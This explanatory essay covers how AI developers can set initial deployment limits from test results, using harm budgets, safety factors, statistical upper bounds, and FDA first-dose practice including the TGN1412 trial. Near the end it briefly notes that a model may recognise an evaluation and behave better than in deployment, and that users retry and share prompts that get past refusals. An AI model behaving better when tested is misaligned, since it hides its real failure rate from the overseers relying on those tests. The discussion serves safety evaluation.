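# Setting initial deployment limits for AI systems from proxy evaluation results

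## What an initial deployment limit is and what it is calculated from

An initial deployment limit is a cap that a developer places on the use of an AI system when it first releases the system, whether inside the company or to the public. Developers have to choose the cap before they have any record of how the system behaves in real use, so they calculate it from the results of proxy evaluations, which are tests that stand in for behaviour nobody can observe yet. Suppose a company has built a coding agent, a system that writes and runs software with little supervision, and the agent never deleted files without permission in 30,000 test tasks. The company must now decide whether to allow a hundred tasks in the first month, a hundred thousand, or none.

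A developer can calculate an initial deployment limit by deciding how much harm it will accept in the first stage, estimating from the tests how often harm could plausibly occur, adjusting that rate for differences between the tests and real use, and dividing the resulting limit by a safety factor. Drug developers choose the first human dose of a new drug in a broadly similar way. The individual steps have precedents in risk management and toxicology, but combining them for AI is an inference from those precedents and needs its own justification.

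### Exposure and its units

Exposure is the amount of use that creates risk, and developers can measure it in tasks, users, hours of running time or permissions granted. Tasks are the most convenient unit for a calculation because testers also count in tasks, so a developer can multiply the failure rate per task by the number of tasks users will run to get the expected number of failures. A cap on users is easier to enforce, since it only requires control over accounts, and it matters most when the risk depends on who has access. Running time matters for agents, which may take hundreds of actions within one task and can go wrong at any of them.

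Permissions change the rate of harm per task rather than the amount of use, because allowing an agent to send email or write to a live database makes harms possible that could not occur before.

Older industries tend to set limits per unit of exposure to the hazard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. An airline that switches to longer routes accumulates more exposure under this limit, even if it flies no more often. Nuclear regulators use plant-years or reactor-years.

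A cap on one unit, such as users, can leave another, such as running time, almost unlimited. Suppose a developer releases the coding agent to 20 users. If each runs ten half-hour tasks a day, the agent works 100 hours a day. If each keeps five copies running around the clock, it works 2,400 hours a day, possibly on fewer tasks. If risk grows with running time, the cap on users has allowed 24 times the exposure the developer intended. A cap on tasks has the same weakness if a single task can include a week of work. Developers can prevent this by capping two units together, for instance at 2,000 tasks of at most half an hour each, and by keeping permissions fixed while the cap applies.

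### What the tests measure

Developers run several kinds of tests before a release, but only some produce a number that can be used to calculate an initial deployment limit.

Capability tests measure what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Testers ask the model to carry out an attack and work hard to bring out everything it can do through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts, which is known as elicitation. The result is the level of difficulty at which the model can complete intrusions. Solving 40% of a set of hacking exercises does not show that a model has a 40% chance of hacking someone in ordinary use, because the testers requested an attack every time.

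Propensity tests concern what a system tends to do, in the informal contrast that Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) draw in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that some failures come from a tendency rather than a lack of skill. One of its test items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, with average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A model may be able to work out these averages and still take the certain $10 because it leans towards caution.

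A propensity test yields a rate per task if testers give the system realistic tasks and count how often it misbehaves. Many propensity tests don't produce such a rate. For example, the battery by Romero and colleagues covers 28 tendencies, from risk aversion to need for power, and uses multiple-choice items to place a model on a scale from −3 to +3. A position on that scale is useful for comparing models, but it is again a level, so it can't be multiplied by a number of tasks.

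Safeguard tests measure what gets past a system's protections, such as its training to refuse certain requests or the filters around it. Some give a rate per attempt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the institute's grading of AI companies, describes one company's framework that requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. To turn that into a rate per task, the developer also needs to know how often users send such queries. If 1 task in 1,000 contains one, the ceiling of 1 in 20 corresponds to a restricted answer in 1 task in 20,000. But people who want a forbidden answer try again, and ten independent attempts at 1 in 20 each would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. The developer therefore has to decide whether to count successful attempts or determined users who eventually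 succeed. Other safeguard tests produce only a level, such as the number of hours an expert needed to get past the protections.

### The harm budget

The harm budget, B, is the expected number of harmful events of a stated kind that a developer accepts during one stage of deployment. For the coding agent, it might be one unauthorised deletion of a user's files in the first month. The expected number is an average over many possible first months, so more than one deletion could occur in the actual month even if the deployment is within budget.

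A developer has to specify the period a budget covers and which events count toward it. A budget of one event per month allows twelve times as much harm in a year as a budget of one event per year. Koessler and colleagues illustrate the second choice with US rocket launches, where the regulator once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast) and later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which hardly changed the total. Likewise, a company that allows itself one event for each of ten kinds of harm has a total budget of ten. Where the harm already occurs without AI, as with cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues advise counting the absolute increase that the system causes, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

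In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos and colleagues prefer to express such a tolerance as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time, for instance less than a given chance of a given sum in economic damage per year. When a harm's severity is hard to quantify, they accept a cap on the probability that a described scenario occurs.

### The debate over explicit risk thresholds

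A harm budget is a form of risk threshold, but AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes risk thresholds, which quantify unacceptable risk, from capability thresholds, which name abilities that could pose unacceptable risk without countermeasures.

Koessler and colleagues argue for defining the limit in terms of risk. Society cares about harm, and capabilities are only a proxy for it, so a company that monitors capabilities may spend its effort on harmless ones. Measuring risk in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company hold cyber and biological risk to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds might allow very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Setting the limit in advance ties the risk estimate to an action and makes it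 harder for a company to decide afterward that a high estimate is acceptable. They add that a risk limit doesn't prescribe how a company meets it, so regulators need not lock in today's safety measures.

Koessler and colleagues also set out the objections, and give most weight to the difficulty of estimating risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The worst outcomes are rare, and some are unforeseen. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A limit also creates an incentive to produce low estimates. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge separate steps on the path to harm. Choosing the limit also requires judging what a human life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Other industries have not converged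 on an answer. In a survey they cite, the accepted likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve. For initial deployment limits, this means the calculated number is better treated as a maximum that other evidence can lower than as permission to deploy up to that number. The objection about estimation also applies more strongly to some risks than to others. A developer can measure how often an agent deletes files by running enough tasks, but it has no comparable way to measure the chance that a model contributes to a biological attack.

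Experts also have mixed views on numerical thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. Of the respondents, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative, the highest such share for any statement. They agreed much more strongly that a company should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold (a mean of 1.49 on a scale from −2 to 2).

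Developers still most often express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which lists how to tie these thresholds to actual harms as an open problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies and found none that expresses its risk tolerance as severity times probability. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but does not make clear what probability of such a harm it would accept.

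Stelling and colleagues also report that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards. This seems to conflict with the rule of 1 in 20 restricted queries, unless they counted such a rule as an indicator of risk. Either way, such numbers are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, says that recently updated company frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. It urges Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable or quantitative.

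In nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies must show that they meet it (Behrens and Özcan, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*). The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires operators to keep the estimated frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The AI industry mainly governs itself, so a developer that adopts a harm budget today will usually choose its own. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents agreed least with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds (a mean of −1.43). A company can partly address this objection by publishing B, and its reasons for choosing that value, before the test results come in.

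### The formula

With a budget in hand, the limit follows from a short piece of arithmetic. If users run N tasks and each carries a probability r of causing the harm, the expected number of harmful events is N × r. The developer does not know r. It has an upper bound p, the highest rate per test task that the results leave plausible, and a conversion factor c, its best estimate of the rate in deployment divided by the rate in the test. Putting c × p in the place of r and requiring that the expected harm stay within the budget gives N × c × p ≤ B. Dividing the largest permitted N by a safety factor F then leaves room for errors that neither p nor c captures:

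N = B / (F × c × p)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Harm budget: expected harmful events accepted in the stage | 1 |
| F | Safety factor: allowance for errors outside p and c | 5 |
| c | Conversion factor: rate in deployment divided by rate in the test | 1 |
| p | Upper bound on the harm rate per test task, at 95% one-sided confidence | 1 in 10,000 |
| N | Number of tasks allowed in the stage | 2,000 |

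In the example, p is roughly the value that 30,000 test tasks with no failures would support. The formula would allow 10,000 tasks without the safety factor and 2,000 with it. If the true failure rate in deployment were 1 in 10,000, 2,000 tasks would cause 0.2 failures on average. The chance of at least one failure would be about 18% if failures are independent, compared with about 63% at 10,000 tasks.

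Changing any input by some factor raises or lowers the limit by the same factor. If real users provoke the harm ten times as often as the test did, c is 10 and the limit falls to 200 tasks. Doubling the budget B doubles the limit, so a carelessly chosen B can make the limit wrong even if the test was careful.

The formula counts tasks, so it works only while the tasks in deployment resemble those in the test. Suppose the test tasks took half an hour each and the risk accrues by the hour. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per task is then 1 in 5,000 per hour. If the 2,000 tasks in deployment take ten hours each, the agent runs for 20,000 hours and the expected number of events is four, which is four times the budget despite the safety factor of 5.

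Deleted files, leaked records and mistaken payments suit this treatment because a developer can count them, each does limited damage, and the company can halt the release after the first few. With a catastrophic harm, the developer has no such chance to stop and learn. A budget of one expected biological attack would be absurd, so B has to be a small probability that the event happens at all during the stage. If B is one in a million and the other inputs of the example stay the same, the formula gives N = 0.002, which is less than one task, so the developer cannot deploy. To get back to 2,000 tasks, the developer would have to show a harm rate below 1 in 10 billion per task, and a test of 30,000 tasks is far too small to show that. The developer can instead withdraw the permission that makes the harm possible, or show through capability tests with strong elicitation that the model cannot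 do the dangerous thing at all. If it can do neither, making the release smaller does not solve the problem.

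## How the first human dose of a new drug is set

Before a new drug is first given to people, its developer has results only from animals and cell cultures. *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005), a non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out five steps for using such results to set a maximum first dose for healthy adult volunteers. A developer can always start lower. The FDA wants the first dose to avoid toxicity but also to be high enough for the trial to reach its objectives reasonably quickly.

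### The five steps

The developer first finds the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) for each animal species, which is the highest tested dose that does not significantly increase adverse effects compared with a control group. An adverse effect can be a visible injury, a warning marker such as raised liver enzymes, or an exaggerated form of the drug's intended action. An effect that matters biologically counts even if it is not statistically significant. The FDA expects experts to disagree about borderline cases and suggests counting any effect that would be unacceptable if the first dose caused it in a volunteer.

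In the second step, developers convert each NOAEL to a human equivalent dose. Toxicologists express doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but toxic doses tend to be more similar across species when expressed per square metre of body surface. A 60 kg person has about 37 kg for each square metre of surface, and a 150 g rat has about 6 kg. The ratio is 6.2, so developers divide a rat dose in mg/kg by 6.2 to get the human equivalent. The divisor is 12.3 for mice, 3.1 for the usual laboratory monkeys and 1.8 for dogs.

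The evidence for this conversion comes mainly from studies of cancer drugs in the 1960s. Surface area grows roughly with body weight to the power 0.67, but later analyses of the same drugs found that a power of 0.75 fitted better. The FDA kept surface area, partly because toxicologists already used it widely and partly because it gives lower starting doses. A power of 0.75 would raise the human equivalent of a rat dose by 57% on average. The FDA acknowledges that there are no data on the best way to convert NOAELs, since the cancer studies compared doses that did cause harm.

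In the third step, the developer chooses the most appropriate species. By default this is the most sensitive one, meaning the species with the lowest human equivalent dose, but the developer can choose another if it predicts human reactions better. Antisense drugs cause the same dose-limiting reaction in monkeys as in people, but not in rodents, so the monkey result usually sets the dose even if the rat result is lower. The FDA describes another case in which the rat was pharmacologically more relevant, but the developer used the dog because dogs had developed heart damage that doctors could not have monitored in volunteers.

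In the fourth step, the developer divides the chosen human equivalent dose by a safety factor, normally 10. In the fifth, the developer compares the result with the pharmacologically active dose, which is the lowest dose that produces the intended effect in animals, converted to a human equivalent. If the active dose is lower, the developer may have reason to reduce the starting dose. The FDA adds that some drugs, including blood thinners and monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made versions of immune proteins), can cause harm when their intended effect is too strong. For these drugs, the active dose may be a better indicator of potential harm than the NOAEL.

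Suppose a developer has tested a drug in rats and dogs:

| Species | NOAEL (mg/kg) | Divisor | Human equivalent dose (mg/kg) | After a safety factor of 10 (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 50 | 6.2 | about 8 | about 0.8 |
| Dog | 20 | 1.8 | about 11 | about 1.1 |

The dog looks more sensitive before conversion because it tolerates only 20 mg/kg. After conversion, the rat is more sensitive and sets the maximum starting dose at about 0.8 mg/kg, or 48 mg for a 60 kg person. A developer who picked the species before converting would have used the dog and started at a dose more than a third higher. If 2 mg/kg produced the intended effect in rats, the equivalent human dose would be about 0.3 mg/kg, and the fifth step would give a reason to start below 0.8 mg/kg.

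### Where the factor of 10 comes from

The FDA describes the factor of 10 as historically accepted and does not derive it. Toxicologists have used tenfold factors since at least the 1950s, when two FDA scientists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed a hundredfold margin for chemicals in food. Others later interpreted the hundred as ten for differences between animals and people, multiplied by ten for differences among people. The factor for first doses resembles that rule, but the FDA justifies it by listing the errors it should allow for. People may be more sensitive to the drug than animals are, or may absorb and break it down differently. Animals also can't report a headache or a mental disturbance, so a study can miss these effects.

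The FDA advises a larger safety factor when an error in the dose would do more damage or be harder to notice. If the dose-response curve is steep, a dose slightly above the safe level can cause much more harm. If the harm is irreversible, stopping the trial won't undo it. If doctors can't monitor the harm or it comes without early signs, they may not know when to stop. The evidence can also be a reason for a larger factor, for example if a study tested few dose levels, no earlier drug has acted on the same biological target in people, or the animals respond poorly to the drug for reasons specific to their species. The FDA does not say how much each of these should increase the factor and leaves that largely to judgement.

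A factor below 10 may be acceptable for a drug from a well-understood class, or when the harm is reversible, predictable and easy to monitor. It may also be acceptable if the animal study lasted longer than the planned trial. The FDA expects a developer to explain any factor other than 10, particularly a lower one.

### How study design affects the NOAEL

The NOAEL is always one of the tested doses, so it depends on how far apart those doses are. Suppose rats are harmed only by doses above 90 mg/kg. A study at 25, 50 and 100 mg/kg would give a NOAEL of 50, while one at 10, 30 and 90 would give 90. With the second study, the rat's human equivalent dose in the example would rise to about 14.5 mg/kg, and the dog would set the starting dose instead. The FDA notes that doses in toxicology studies often differ by a factor of two, but the gaps can be wider. *Determination of starting dose of the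 T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* describes a study in monkeys at 0.1, 1 and 10 micrograms per kilogram. The NOAEL was 0.1, and the next dose up caused a moderate rise in an inflammatory protein, so the highest harmless dose could have been almost ten times the NOAEL.

Wide spacing between doses can make the starting dose too low, but small groups of animals tend to make it too high. If a dose harms one animal in five, a group of six will show no harm about 26% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a group of 30. A smaller study is therefore more likely to miss the harm and produce a higher NOAEL, and so a higher starting dose in people.

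An alternative, the benchmark dose, corrects this. Toxicologists fit a curve to the results at all doses, choose a small level of harm, such as 10% more animals affected than in the control group, and estimate the dose that would cause it. They usually take the lower end of the confidence interval around that estimate as their starting dose. A small study gives a wider interval, and so a lower starting dose.

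As a simplified example, suppose no animal is harmed at 50 mg/kg and the risk grows in proportion to the dose. With ten animals, a harm rate of up to 26% at that dose is still plausible at 95% confidence, so a dose as low as 19 mg/kg might harm 10% of animals. With 20 animals, the highest plausible rate falls to 14% and the corresponding dose rises to 36 mg/kg. But the NOAEL would be 50 mg/kg in both cases. The benchmark dose has its own difficulties, because toxicologists have to choose the level of harm and the shape of the curve, and they need results at enough doses to fit it. The FDA's procedure uses the NOAEL.

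### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody that the German company TeGenero developed to treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the surface of T cells, which are immune cells that help direct the body's response to infection. T cells normally need signals through both CD28 and a second receptor to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone.

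TeGenero tested the drug in cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys because it bound to their CD28 about as strongly as to human CD28, but bound poorly to rodent CD28. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks. Some treated animals had moderately higher levels of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells release to trigger inflammation, but showed no signs of illness. TeGenero took 50 mg/kg as the NOAEL.

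*Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation by Sims, an AstraZeneca scientist who served on an industry taskforce on early trials, shows how TeGenero calculated the first human dose of TGN1412. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, which TeGenero divided by 3.1 to get a human equivalent dose of 16 mg/kg. The default safety factor of 10 would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero used a factor of 160 and arrived at 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose. The way TeGenero converted the monkey dose to a human one was also cautious. The FDA recommends converting by weight alone for proteins heavier than 100,000 daltons that enter the bloodstream directly, and TGN1412 weighed about 150,000. Converting by weight and applying the default safety factor would have allowed 5 mg/kg, fifty times the dose that the volunteers received.

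On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men received the drug at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London, and two others received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) reported in *Cytokine storm in a phase 1 trial of the anti-CD28 monoclonal antibody* that within 90 minutes all six who received the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction throughout the body, with headache, muscle pain, nausea and diarrhoea. Their T cells had released a massive surge of cytokines, and several of their organs failed. They were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, and all six survived. The NZ Herald reported that one man lost his toes and some of his fingers. According to Attarwala, the staff left so little time between injections that the first man was already ill when the sixth received his dose.

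Researchers first suspected a small difference between the human and monkey CD28 receptors, and Attarwala repeats a claim that part of CD28 differs by up to 4%. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* contradicts this with gene sequences from 25 monkeys, which showed that the part of CD28 outside the cell, where the drug binds, was identical to the human version. Even so, the monkeys' T cells did not show the calcium response that accompanies activation.

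*Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression* (Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues, 2010) traced the failure to effector memory T cells, which have met an infection before and can respond quickly. In people, these cells carry CD28 and were the most likely source of the cytokines. In cynomolgus monkeys, they lack CD28, so the drug had nothing to bind to on them (Pallardy and Hünig, 2010, *Primate testing of TGN1412*). *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody design, says that activation also required the other end of the antibody to attach to further receptors, and that researchers seem to have underestimated this.

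The monkey result was accurate for monkeys but had little bearing on this reaction in people, and the larger safety factor could not correct for that. The FDA's guidance contained two warnings that applied. It named monoclonal antibodies among the drugs whose intended action can itself be toxic, and it listed new biological targets as a reason for a larger safety factor. TeGenero used a larger factor but still calculated the dose from the monkeys' tolerance rather than from the drug's effect on human cells.

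### The minimal anticipated biological effect level

The minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) is the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people, whether harmful or not. Sims argues that starting from the lowest dose likely to be active is better than starting from the highest dose likely to be safe. Researchers estimate the MABEL from how the drug works, mainly by testing it on human cells and calculating how much of the drug's target a given dose would occupy.

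For TGN1412, Sims calculated what share of CD28 receptors the drug would occupy straight after injection. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg in a 70 kg man, which gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar in 2.5 litres of blood plasma. About 17.8 nanomolar remains unbound once binding reaches equilibrium. Half the receptors are occupied at an unbound concentration of 1.88 nanomolar, so the share occupied is 17.8 / (17.8 + 1.88), or about 90%. Such a high share may suit a drug that blocks a receptor, but TGN1412 activated it. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports that later measurements under these conditions found lower occupancy, about 45% to 80%. Even 45% is far above the 10% ceiling that Sims suggests for a drug of this kind.

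Keeping occupancy below 10% gives a starting dose of about 0.001 mg/kg. Sims checked this against an experiment with the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived. That antibody made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre, a concentration that corresponds to about 0.003 mg/kg in a person, although nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength. The 0.001 mg/kg dose is one hundredth of what the volunteers received. TeGenero would have needed a safety factor of 16,000 to reach it from the human equivalent dose of 16 mg/kg. Attarwala writes that TeGenero did consider the MABEL, but the calculation Sims sets out uses only the monkey result.

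Estimating a MABEL takes more judgement than dividing a NOAEL, and Sims says there is no simple algorithm for it. The estimate also depends on knowing which biological effect to look for. Fialuridine, a drug against hepatitis B, damaged the liver through a process separate from its action on the virus, so a low first dose based on that action would not have revealed the danger. Attarwala reports that animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than patients received, and that a pilot study of 43 patients over two to four weeks showed no liver damage at first examination. In a longer trial, the first patient fell ill in the thirteenth week. The investigators stopped treatment, but five patients died and two others survived only after liver transplants.

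After the TGN1412 trial, the British government set up an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The group made 22 recommendations in December 2006 (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). One was to give the first dose of a drug like TGN1412 to a single person and wait for any reaction before treating anyone else. The 0.1 mg/kg dose would still have been unsafe, but probably only one man would have been injured instead of six.

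The European Medicines Agency (EMA) followed in 2007 with guidance on high-risk drugs. According to *Setting the first in human dose*, training material from the European patients' academy EUPATI, developers use the MABEL for many biotechnology drugs and for drugs with identified risk factors. They then apply a safety factor based on considerations such as the drug's novelty, its potency and how species-specific its action is. EMA's revised guidance, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018. It also covers later dose increases, the maximum dose and the criteria for stopping a trial, and EMA emphasises defining what remains uncertain about the drug at each stage.

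### What carries over to AI

The parts of the drug calculation correspond closely to those of the formula for an initial deployment limit, N = B / (F × c × p):

| First human dose | Initial deployment limit |
|---|---|
| NOAEL in each species | Upper bound p from each proxy evaluation |
| Divisor for body surface area | Conversion factor c |
| Most sensitive species after conversion | Governing result |
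| Safety factor, normally 10 | Safety factor F |
| No counterpart, since the first dose should cause no adverse reactions | Harm budget B |

The same order of steps applies to AI, since a developer should convert test results to deployment conditions before deciding which result is the most concerning. The practice of starting from a default safety factor and explaining any departure from it also applies, although nothing in toxicology shows that 10 is the right default for AI.

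The benchmark dose is a better model for p than the NOAEL is, because p is an upper bound and less testing leaves a higher failure rate plausible. With 300 failure-free test tasks instead of 30,000, p would be about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the limit for the coding agent in the earlier example would fall from 2,000 tasks to 20. An AI developer who followed the NOAEL and treated "no failures observed" as the result would get the same answer from both numbers of tasks.

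The comparison between a dose and a number of tasks is weaker. Lowering a drug's dose reduces the harm to each person who takes it, often to nothing. Lowering a cap on tasks leaves each task as dangerous as before and only reduces the number of chances for something to go wrong. The cap is closer to a limit on how many volunteers receive a drug, such as dosing one man first, which would have limited the damage from TGN1412. Permissions are closer to the dose because they change the rate of harm per task.

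For harms too severe to allow even once, a developer could borrow from the MABEL. The developer would work out the least access with which the system could cause the harm and start below that level, even if the system behaved well in tests with more access. As with the MABEL, this requires knowing how the harm could come about.

AI developers also have no equivalent of body surface area for converting results from a test environment to a company's real systems. Body surface area is an imperfect guide, but it applies to thousands of compounds because mammals share much of their biology, and toxicologists can check it against drugs that people have already taken. An AI developer has to estimate c from the differences between a particular test and a particular deployment, and the estimate may not hold for the next model.

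The drug procedure also assumes that the subject does not recognise the test and change its behaviour. Monkeys in a toxicity study don't do this, but a model may recognise an evaluation and behave better in it than in deployment. The test can then understate p by an unknown amount, and running more of the same tasks would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Some users will also look for prompts that make a system cause harm and share the ones that work, so the failure rate can rise after release even if the test measured it correctly.

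Finally, a drug's molecule stays the same between the animal study and the trial, while developers often update AI systems after testing them. New training, a new tool or changed instructions can alter how often a system fails. A limit set for one version therefore applies only to that version with the same tools and permissions. To keep the limit after an update, the developer needs evidence that the failure rate has not risen.

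## How much a test result shows about the failure rate

A test without failures makes high failure rates implausible, but it doesn't show that a system never fails. An agent that deletes a file without permission once in 50,000 tasks has a 55% chance of completing 30,000 tasks with no such deletion. A developer can use the test result to calculate how high the failure rate could still be. This upper bound is p in the formula for an initial deployment limit.

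### Tests with no failures

Suppose every task has the same probability p of failure, and a failure on one task doesn't make failure on another more likely. The chance that all n tasks succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Cook (2010) derives it this way in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. Doctors use it too, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise think a technique is safe because none of their first patients came to harm.

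For the coding agent's 30,000 clean tasks, the rule gives the upper bound of 1 in 10,000 used earlier. The approximation is slightly too high for small tests. With ten tasks it gives 30%, while the exact equation gives 26%.

The 95% refers to how often the method works. If the agent's true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, it would complete 30,000 tasks without a failure only 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

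Statistical software may report a slightly higher bound for the same result. A standard 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, but a rate can't be below zero, so with no failures the interval has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. The bound is then about 3.7/n, or 1 in 8,100 for the coding agent.

Substituting 3/n for p in the formula for the limit gives N = B × n / (3 × F × c). With a harm budget of 1, a safety factor of 5 and a conversion factor of 1, N is n/15, so the developer can allow one task in deployment for every 15 it has tested without a failure. A first stage of a million tasks would require 15 million such tests. For very rare failures, the number of tests required becomes impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about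 three billion runs without a failure.

### Tests with failures

If the test produced k failures in n tasks, the upper bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. When k is above zero, the bound has no simple formula, but standard software calculates it. When failures are rare, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two, 10.5 for five and 17 for ten. The table shows the effect on the coding agent's limit, with the other inputs unchanged.

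| Failures in 30,000 tasks | Observed rate | Upper bound p | Limit N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 950 |
| 5 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 2,850 | 570 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,770 | 350 |

A single failure lowers the limit by more than a third, and the bound is then almost five times the observed failure rate. With ten failures the bound is only 1.7 times the observed rate, because the developer has more information about how often the agent fails.

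A developer can make up for failures with more testing, but the number of tasks needed rises quickly. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 47,000 tasks in total if one fails and 105,000 if five fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same pattern in tests of software that controls a simulated robot. About 45 runs without a failure were enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, but the number needed grew rapidly as the observed rate approached 5%.

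The bound is valid only if the developer counts every test it ran. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing a test of 30,000 tasks without a failure. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance of at least one clean result is about 23%. Reporting only the clean result would make the agent look safer than it is.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) notes that bounds designed for a fixed number of tests generally lose their guarantee if testers look at the results to decide when to stop. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of tests in advance or by using an "anytime-valid" bound, which holds whenever they stop. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, such a bound requires only a small multiple of the usual number of tests.

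### How strong the evidence from a clean result is

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, examines how much a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses about a model, one with a given harm rate and one with half that rate, using mathematics that Kaur describes as elementary. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the lower rate.

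A test that finds no harmful responses is strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses on a test of that size, and a model with a rate of 0.05% has a 77% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77, so someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should afterward give the higher one a probability of 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

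Kaur also calculates the chance of "false certification", in which a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful responses in the test. Keeping this chance below 5% takes 299 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and 2,995 at 0.1%. This is the rule of three in reverse, since 3/299 is about 1%. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, which is too few for the 0.1% rate.

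How low the ratio needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. If developers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

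These results assume independent prompts and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule, such as one that also counts borderline responses, raises the measured rate and can make a rare harm common enough to test for. The harm rates are also assumed, because developers have published few measurements for their most advanced models.

A developer can set an initial limit without enough data to distinguish a harm rate from half that rate. After 520 prompts without a failure, the upper bound on the rate is 1 in 174. With the same budget and safety factor as before, the formula allows about 35 tasks. The developer hasn't shown that the model is safe but can still justify a very small release.

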